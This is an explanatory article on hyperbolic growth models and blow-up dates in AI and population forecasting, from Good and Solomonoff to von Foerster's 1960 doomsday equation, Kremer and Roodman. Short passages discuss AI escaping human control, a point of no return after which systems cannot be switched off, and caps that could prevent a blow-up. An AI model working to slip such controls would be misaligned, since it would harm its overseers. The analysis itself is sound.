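# Accelerationist growth models and tipping-point calculations in AI forecasting, and why they are hard to validate

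## What the arguments claim and the mathematics behind them

Accelerationist growth models are mathematical models in which the percentage growth rate of some quantity, such as world output, computing power or the ability of AI systems, rises as the quantity grows. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI might transform the economy or escape human control. Some models give a calendar date on which the quantity becomes infinite. Others give a tipping point, a threshold beyond which AI progress would continue without further outside push. An early example is a 1960 equation for world population, and recent models simulate the research process inside AI companies.

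The word "accelerationist" here describes the shape of the growth and implies no enthusiasm for it. Accelerationism is also a movement. The British philosopher Nick Land argued from the 1990s on that capitalism and technology drive each other forward and that nobody should hold them back. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which formed online in 2022, urges people to build AI as fast as they can. Someone who works with the equations may well want the opposite. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studies the most explosive cases in detail, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists speed limits, enforced pauses and outright bans among the possible responses.

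### The argument as a chain

The statistician I. J. Good connected AI to this kind of growth in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

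The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea and gave a new date range for it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He used "singularity" to mean a point where "our models must be discarded", so that nobody before it can foresee what comes after. If he was wrong, he expected that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and that nothing would ever "wake up".

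Good's reasoning, with the parts that he left implicit filled in, comes to five claims:

1. AI systems speed up research, including research on AI.
2. That research produces more capable AI systems.
3. Each round of improvement is large enough to drive the next, so the loop sustains itself and quickens.
4. No shortage of computing power, data, time or ideas stops the loop early.
5. The resulting systems cross a dangerous threshold before anyone can respond.

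Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. Researchers have already observed its beginnings. Ord mentions AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016), AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), and current systems that help to write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They show that AI contributes to AI research, but not how much it speeds up the field as a whole.

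Few dispute that research produces better systems, but how fast they improve depends on the scale used to measure them. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses computer chess to cast doubt on Good's argument. For more than thirty years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. If AI research works like chess, exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains, and the feedback loop never leads to runaway growth. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one for research ability, so the chess record does not settle the matter.

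The rest of the chain consists of estimates and assumptions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case that the loop can sustain itself, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that AI software likely improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which in their model is enough for progress to accelerate. But they measured effort by the number of human researchers, so applying the estimate to automated research is an assumption. They also treat the fixed stock of computing power as a major obstacle.

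Ord lists several other limits that could stop the loop: what any reasoner can know without doing experiments, what silicon chips can deliver, what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and what the available training data contain. Flaws in the AI system that started the loop might also stall it sooner. Ord expects the loop to reach some limit, but no one has measured how far above present systems that limit lies.

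The claim that fast progress leads to danger rests on argument alone. Ord suggests that a self-improving loop would speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rival would also have a much larger lead in capability, which favours a winner-take-all outcome.

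Each added claim makes a chain like this less likely to hold. Someone who gives claims 3, 4 and 5 a 70% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, must give the whole chain about 34%. But refuting the claim of a self-sustaining loop would rule out only one route to danger. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then speeds it up no further. The field would still make a decade of progress every year, without an explosion.

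The philosopher David Chalmers makes the argument without equations in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons from human-level AI to AI above the human level, and from there to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. He deliberately keeps the time spans loose, with "within centuries" for human-level AI and "within decades" for each later step. Predicting an actual date requires an equation for the speed of the self-improvement loop.

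### The core equation

Let A be the quantity that grows, for instance a measure of AI capability, and let dA/dt be the amount by which it grows per unit of time. The standard assumption is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. (Ord and some other writers use the letter r for p.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which the rest of the argument turns on:

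g = kA^(p−1)

If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate, g, falls as A rises. At p = 0, A follows a straight line, and at p = ½ it grows with the square of time. If p equals 1, g is constant and A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, g rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth with a rising percentage rate is called superexponential, and the kind this equation produces is hyperbolic.

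Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, the blow-up date. To find it, collect the terms in A on one side of the equation, so that A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the present level A₀:

A(t)^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt

With p above 1, the left-hand side is one divided by a positive power of A, so it reaches zero exactly when A becomes infinite. The right-hand side reaches zero at t = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k). Since kA₀^(p−1) is the present growth rate g, this simplifies to

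time left = 1/((p−1)g)

The result is convenient because k and the units of A drop out, so the date depends on only two numbers. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive the same expression as an upper limit on the blow-up date when capability grows at least as fast as the equation prescribes and p is above 1. They also show that no blow-up occurs at p = 1 or below if k stays bounded.

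For a quantity that now grows by 3% a year, the equation gives the following.

| Growth exponent p | Growth rate after A has doubled | Time left to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% | never |
| 1 | 3% | never |
| 1.1 | 3.2% | about 333 years |
| 1.5 | 4.2% | about 67 years |
| 2 | 6% | about 33 years |

Moving p from 1.1 to 2 brings the singularity forward by three centuries if today's growth rate is held fixed. But p is hard to estimate from data when it is close to 1, where the estimate matters most. With p = 1.1 and an initial growth rate of 3%, the hyperbolic quantity multiplies by 5.1 over fifty years, compared with 4.5 for plain exponential growth at 3%, and its growth rate rises to about 3.5%. A few bad decades or a revision of the statistics could hide a difference of that size, even though only the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity, 283 years after the fifty-year period ends.

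The formula holds throughout the curve, so it also describes the approach to the blow-up. At p = 2, the growth rate is 10% a year ten years before the blow-up and 100% a year one year before it. By then the quantity is only about 33 times its starting level. Almost all of the growth happens in the last months, where the model is least reliable.

Writers often confuse exponential growth, superexponential growth and blow-up. Vinge feared an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity at a finite date. A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a blow-up either. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth is superexponential, but the measure is finite at every future date. The same is true if dA/dt = A log A, which makes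 A grow as an exponential of an exponential. Every superexponential path under dA/dt = kA^p has a blow-up date, but this follows from choosing a power law. Ord argues that the choice is unsafe for AI in particular, because a blow-up also requires the time for one turn of the loop to shrink towards zero.

### Solomonoff's self-designing computers

The simplest worked case is computers that design faster computers. Suppose that doubling computing speed takes two years of work, and that AI systems as able as human engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The following doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

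If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, p = 2 in the core equation. If the first doubling takes two years, the present growth rate is 25% a year, and 1/((2−1) × 0.25) gives the same four years.

Ord credits this example to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The mechanism is indeed his, but the two-year series matches a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. The original calculation is slower, and money enters into it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a cost of computing that halves every four years. He assumed that the halving time would drop to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Let c be the size of the whole research community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. R is the rate of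 spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = Rx  and  (dx/dt)/x = ac, with a = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

Spending enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the equation behaves like the core equation with p = 2. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy capacity equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff calculated that the infinity was 4.62 years away. He got 11.11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.51 years at R = 0.01. (Integrating his equation gives slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.) Any positive budget eventually leads to the infinity, and cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the time to reach it less than five times as long.

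To date the infinity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then and, at his rate of decline, about 100 million by 2025. With ten million dollars a year to spend, the infinity would follow about 11 years later, around 2036. This date depends on someone having found a general theory of problem solving by then, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years. In an afterthought, he allowed that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and that his estimate of the machine size needed to match the human community might be too high by at least as much.

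The precision of the 11.11 years therefore applies only to the final stage. Chalmers objected to hardware extrapolations in general because he thought the main bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms, and trends in chip prices can't be used to predict when that will happen. Yudkowsky's own forecast from hardware trends, a singularity by 2021, did not come true, and he had disowned the argument long before then.

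### Infinity, tipping points and points of no return

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down as the infinite point approaches. He thought the weak spot in his own equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. Instead of infinite growth, he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the word "singularity", to the same effect.

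A growth model that fails at its end point can still be useful before then. Exponential growth describes the early spread of a population well, although crowding later bends the curve into an S. Ord defends hyperbolic models in a similar way, arguing that one might hold for only a short time and still cover a huge range of capability if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away. This defence is fair, but the forecaster then has to show that the model holds over the range that matters, and the date at which it reaches infinity doesn't help to show that.

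Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. When a system becomes perfectly reliable at some task, that number goes to infinity, even though the success rate has only risen to 100%.

Discussions of AI risk tend to conflate tipping points, infinite growth and irreversibility, which each need separate evidence. A feedback loop passes a tipping point when it becomes strong enough to sustain growth without outside input. An epidemic does so when each patient infects more than one other person on average, so the outbreak grows without new cases from abroad. AI research would do so when automated research improved AI enough to keep progress going without added human effort. An epidemic past its tipping point never becomes infinite, and a vaccine can still end it.

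A blow-up date is a property of an equation, calculated from p and g, so it changes whenever someone re-estimates either of them. A process can pass a tipping point without having a blow-up date, because exponential growth is also self-sustaining.

A point of no return is the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and nothing in dA/dt = kA^p represents a human decision. It could come well before any explosion, for instance if governments came to depend on systems that they could not switch off. It might also never come, even during very fast growth, if someone kept control of the power supply. Jafari and colleagues prove that caps on electricity, limits on throughput and mandatory evaluations can rule out a blow-up within their model. The proof assumes that the operators are still able and willing to impose the caps, which people who fear a point of no return dispute.

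Vinge disputed this in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. On that view, people had already lost the power to prevent superhuman intelligence, decades before it could exist and before any tipping point. But he thought they still had some influence over the result. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can set off and whose path depends partly on the people who start it.

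## The 1960 population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

Researchers fitted the hyperbolic equation to human population long before anyone applied it to AI benchmarks. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated from two thousand years of population estimates that the number of people would become infinite in late 2026, a date that has now passed. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

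### From cooperation to a finite date

Let N be the number of people and a the birth rate minus the death rate, so that dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as population density rises, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If a falls linearly with density, the population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, as fruit fly populations do in milk bottles.

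The authors argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population then makes a stronger coalition, which improves living conditions, and a rises with N. They chose a simple form for this:

a = a₀N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the core equation with a growth exponent of p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

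N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the blow-up date, which the authors named "doomsday". They pointed to cities and mass communication as signs of growing cooperation, but they didn't measure cooperation or its effect on births and deaths. The population figures could therefore test the shape of the curve, but not the explanation for it.

For the figures, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, using reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They threw out estimates that seemed to be copied from one another. The series ran to 1958, although a note says that they left that year out of the calculations. The method of least squares, which picks the constants that minimise the squared errors, gave

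- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

With these constants the formula is N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, and p is about 2.01. The typical error (root mean square) was about 7%. The percentage growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 of it, but the fitted constants give 0.50.)

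The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 or 14 November. The 13th was a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday, and the physicist Victor Yakovenko treats the choice of day as a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). The stated error alone allowed any date from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032.

The authors gave two reasons to trust the extrapolation. First, they said that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, but they didn't print the calculations. Second, they said they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in calendar years since the time of Christ, but the observations covered about three doublings of the population, and the extrapolation added infinitely many.

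### What the authors meant, and the first objections

The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. *Time* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe this would happen and used the equation to draw attention to a case for birth control. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, which in 1960 would have required roughly halving the birth rate.

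Von Foerster's intent is still unclear. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through his papers, describes him in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* as a trained magician who never broke character. An early draft of the paper had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors later changed to "squeezed". When *Science* sent von Foerster a letter it planned to publish, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply.

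Other letters were serious. The demographer Ansley Coale was among those who objected in 1961. Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), a Romanian account of the dispute, reports that mathematicians and demographers dismissed the work as ridiculous. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics said the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply.

This objection was strong, and anyone could have checked it against the formula in 1960. A population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies, and few countries have ever recorded much more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people, or 5%. The formula's growth rate passes 5% in early 2007, when fewer than 20 years are left, so the curve had to fail well before its date. But the objection didn't show when the failure would start, which could still have been decades away.

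In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the authors' 1962 reply as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows if certain trends continue, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. By this distinction, the 1960 paper did not forecast an infinite population. However, the authors also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that their principle of "adequate technology" would hold for at least three more generations. These are forecasts about the trend, and they turned out to be wrong.

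### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the formula's results, using the printed constants, with the actual population. The recorded figures for 1960, 1987 and 2011 come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the others are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
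| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | infinite on 13 November | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's main error was to underestimate population. When the mathematician James Serrin published *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* in *Science* in 1975, the world had about half a billion more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, published there in 1987, found that population was still above the formula's prediction. In a 2010 abstract for the Canadian Mathematical Society, the mathematician Brad Willms found the same for 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections.

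By most standards this is a successful out-of-sample test, because the authors published a formula with fixed constants and new data stayed within about 15% of it for a generation. But the growth rate began to fall near the start of that period. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the growth rate's peak to the early 1960s. The decline also appears in average growth rates, calculated here from the years in which population passed each round number.

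| Period | Recorded growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1960 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–2011 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 2011–2026 | 1.1% | no limit |

Population was ahead of schedule because it had grown faster than the formula predicted until the early 1970s. The lead was about 14% in 1974. Growth then slowed while the formula's rate kept rising, so the lead shrank to 7% by 1987 and disappeared around 1994. A population total adds up all past growth, so it can take decades to show that the growth rate has changed. Umpleby was right about the total in 1987, but the growth rate had already stopped rising, contrary to the hyperbolic model that the total was supposed to confirm. Checking the rate would have exposed the problem during the 1980s.

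The blow-up date also changes a lot if you calculate it from current growth. With p near 2, the time left is roughly one divided by the growth rate. Growth in 1960–1974 gives a date of about 2015, eleven years earlier than the paper's. Growth in 2011–2026 gives about 2105, so the date moved about ninety years later over some fifty years.

Some researchers still relied on the old pattern well after growth had started to slow. Fowler's *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) worked out the mathematics of growth in proportion to the square of population (p = 2) and treated the pattern as already demonstrated. By the late 1990s demographers expected much slower growth. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported a study by Wolfgang Lutz in which world population, then 5.8 billion, would probably never double again, whereas under the formula it would have doubled in about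 15 years.

### Why the growth rate fell

The equation has a single growth rate, but that rate depends on births and deaths, which have different limits. In *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article published in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung shortly before the date, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that growth sped up in recent centuries mainly because fewer people died, especially children. Falling mortality can't keep speeding up growth indefinitely, because once child mortality is low, reducing it further adds little.

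Births then fell too, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half of its 1960 level, close to the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues asked for. Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children, and argues that humanity had a peoplo-stat built in. Speakers at a conference in Vienna on 13 November 2026 debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The fall in births doesn't show that the 1960 warning worked, because people may simply have wanted smaller families.

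Ediev never thought the model could work as a forecast, but he doesn't dismiss the feedback behind it. Larger populations may have produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. If so, the 1960 paper described a real mechanism that ran for centuries and then weakened. Javier Birchenall, an economist quoted in the same article, says the paper's mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. He warns against the same mistake with AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

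The curve fitted past population closely, and the totals for the next three decades seemed to confirm it. But this agreement couldn't show that the conditions behind the growth would last, because the equation didn't include them. Forecasters would have needed evidence about child mortality and how many children parents wanted to anticipate the slowdown in growth.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve from a more general equation in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population, but the derivation can't justify using the curve near its blow-up date. It keeps only the first correction to ordinary exponential growth, an approximation that is accurate only while population's feedback on growth is weak. The curve becomes hyperbolic only when that feedback is strong.

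### Newer fits and newer dates

Yakovenko repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several growth regimes, where von Foerster and his colleagues had found one. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, tripling in roughly three thousand years, and then its growth gradually sped up. Growth jumped around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then on the curve is hyperbolic and, if extrapolated, reaches infinity in 2030.

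Yakovenko's fit for the period before 1700 also has a blow-up date, in the year 3130. This undercuts the claim that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have found the right date to within 110 years. He used modern estimates and a slightly different curve, so he didn't test the claim directly. Still, his result suggests that the date looks stable over two thousand years only if a single curve is fitted to the whole period.

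Yakovenko places the departure from hyperbolic growth after 2000. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, which replots the original formula with newer data, also puts it at around 2000. With Yakovenko's constants, though, the departure seems to start earlier. They give 3.5 billion people in 1960, when there were 3 billion; 5.9 billion in 1987, when there were 5 billion; and 8.5 billion in 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. He judges the fit on a graph of 1/N, where a hyperbola becomes a straight line. By 2000 the calculated and actual values of 1/N are both close to zero, so an error of more than a third in the population takes up only about 3% of the height of a graph that starts in 1700.

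The date is also poorly determined. An earlier abstract of Yakovenko's work, posted by the University of Maryland, used data to 2022 and gave 2026. *Hominid evolution* (Carter, 2010) matched the data before 2000 well with a date near 2040. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gave 2052 ± 10 years, using a more elaborate curve that includes oscillations. According to Mokslas plius, even 2100 fits reasonably well if k rises from 0.99 to 1.17. The original error of 5.5 years covered scatter around one chosen curve, but the choice of curve and data can shift the date by decades.

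Yakovenko argues that growth cannot keep speeding up once its characteristic time is as short as a human life, so he replaces the infinity in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion people that year, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is steep because he chose a curve that is nearly symmetrical around the peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Its estimate for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already above Yakovenko's peak, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

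## Extrapolations from the long history of world output

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed the acceleration of population growth to cooperation, which they never measured. Economists later proposed a more specific mechanism, in which people produce ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. Some also applied the calculation to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, instead of population. This change matters for AI because output could keep accelerating after population growth slows if something other than people can supply the ideas.

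### More people, more ideas

The best-known version comes from the economist Michael Kremer, whose *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

Let N be population, A the level of technology and α a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land, output is

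Y = AN^α

Because α is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the last, and income per person falls as the population grows. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when income is above a certain level, ȳ, and falls when income is below it. In the simplest version this happens instantly, so income per person always equals ȳ. Then

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology supports more people at the same income. With α = 2/3, each 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%.

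The other half of the loop is research. If b is the research productivity of one person, then technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = bN

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(dN/dt)/N = bN/(1−α)

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is the core equation with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted without an economic theory. Under the less generous assumption that each invention adds a constant amount to technology, instead of a constant percentage, p is 1 + α, or about 1.67, and the equation still has a blow-up date.

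Kremer's fuller version of the model no longer goes to infinity. People can only have children so fast, so as technology speeds up, population falls behind and income per person rises. Above some income, people choose smaller families, and population growth peaks and then declines without famine. Kremer built the link between high income and low fertility into the model because other researchers had observed it, so the slowdown is not independent evidence for his theory.

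Kremer tested the simple version by comparing population with the growth rate that followed, over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82 points. For today's 8.3 billion people, Kremer's line implies growth of about 4.3% a year, roughly four times the recorded average since 2011.

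### Five regions cut off by the sea

A trend over time can have many causes, so Kremer also compared regions that had been cut off from one another. Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted and the sea flooded several land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

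By 1500 the regions' levels of technology ranked in the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania came fourth. Its people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order at random, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

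This is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve through world population, but there are only five cases, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. Kremer was less successful at matching the size of the differences. He set the constant b/(1−α) so that his equation gave the Old World's actual density in 1500, 4.85 people per square kilometre. The equation then gave 0.034 for mainland Australia, close to the recorded 0.026, but only 0.056 for the Americas, compared with a recorded 0.36.

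Fitting Kremer's model to the regional populations required a constant about six times as large as the one from world population. With that constant, the model implies that the Old World's 407 million people were growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and that their number would become infinite about 73 years later. Kremer warned that the exercise needed "heroic assumptions", among them equal land quality everywhere. The order of the regions supports a link between population and invention, but it can't determine the model's exponent or the date when population would become infinite.

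### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same history as a series of separate exponentials. He fitted two million years of world product with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson "weakly" inferred that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

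World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth a hundred times faster would double it every ten weeks. But with three growth modes, there are only two jumps from which to estimate the size and timing of the next one.

If new growth modes kept arriving on Hanson's pattern, each would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time, as with Solomonoff's computers. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes this point and concludes that Hanson's approach is also superexponential, although Hanson built it from exponential modes.

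Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette kept the single smooth curve. Their 2001 fit, which reaches infinity in 2052, used a million-year series by the economic historian Brad De Long, as Hanson's did. Like Solomonoff, they took the infinity as a sign that the pattern must break, and wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A curve through past output can't show whether the break will be a boom, a collapse or a gradual slowdown.

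### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account, places it among the big questions behind the organisation's choice of causes, including whether AI could surpass human intelligence. Most economists would forecast growth of about 2.5% a year or less, based on present conditions such as slowing population growth and steady progress in rich countries. Roodman wanted to contrast this with an "outside view", a forecast based only on how often and how much growth has changed in the past.

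His starting equation for output Y is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

The first term is investment that feeds back into growth, and the second is steady depreciation (δ is then negative). B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so the growth exponent is p = 1 + B. Roodman then adds a random shock at every instant, so that in one run of history someone might invent the wheel a thousand years early, while in another nobody ever does.

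Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that he could still solve the equation. If X = Y^(−B), where Y is output, then X falls as output rises and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. So the blow-up date is the moment when a randomly wandering quantity first hits zero, a problem mathematicians had already studied for use in finance. Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve and given no clear measure of uncertainty. Roodman's method predicts each observation from the one before and gives a probability for every possible outcome.

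His preferred estimate uses output since 10,000 BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median blow-up year of 2047 (standard error 8 years). Under the model, the chance that output never blows up is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger.

| Data Roodman used | B | Median blow-up year |
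|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, oldest figures cut to about a third | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
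| Population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman's projected date for the singularity barely moves when he rescales the oldest figures, but it moves a lot when he changes the end of the series. A forecaster who used his method and data in 2000 would have predicted 2031. Another 19 years of data pushed the date back by 16 years, so the projected singularity came only about three years closer. With De Long's figures, the date would have been 2022, which has passed.

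The reason is that growth has fallen short of the model's predictions for decades. Roodman checked where each actual figure fell within the range that the model predicted from the previous one. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were progressively higher in that range. From 1960 on they were steadily lower, and they were also low when he fitted the model only to the data available before each observation. This second check is a real out-of-sample test, and the model has failed it for some sixty years by overpredicting growth.

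Leaving shocks and depreciation aside, the formula for the time left shows that a blow-up in 2047 with B = 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, with the same B, the formula puts the blow-up in about 2069.

The model did worse on other data series. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, income reached infinity by 6600 BCE in the median simulated history. When he began the output series at one million BCE, the fitted model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off economically. He suggests that either humans were lucky, as any species able to write such a paper must have been, or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

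Roodman doesn't take 2047 literally either. Real investment happens in steps, and people would change how much they save and consume if growth became extreme. The energy that reaches the Earth also limits production. In one simulation he let economic activity damage natural resources, and output shot up and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This claim is more defensible than the date but much harder to prove wrong.

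### What the ancient figures contain

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who commented on Roodman's drafts, objected to this line of work because the early output figures are largely constructed from population estimates, and because a few separate accelerations fit the record about as well as one smooth law.

Roodman's description of his sources supports the first complaint. He calculated output by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. He took estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 from the economist Angus Maddison, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer.

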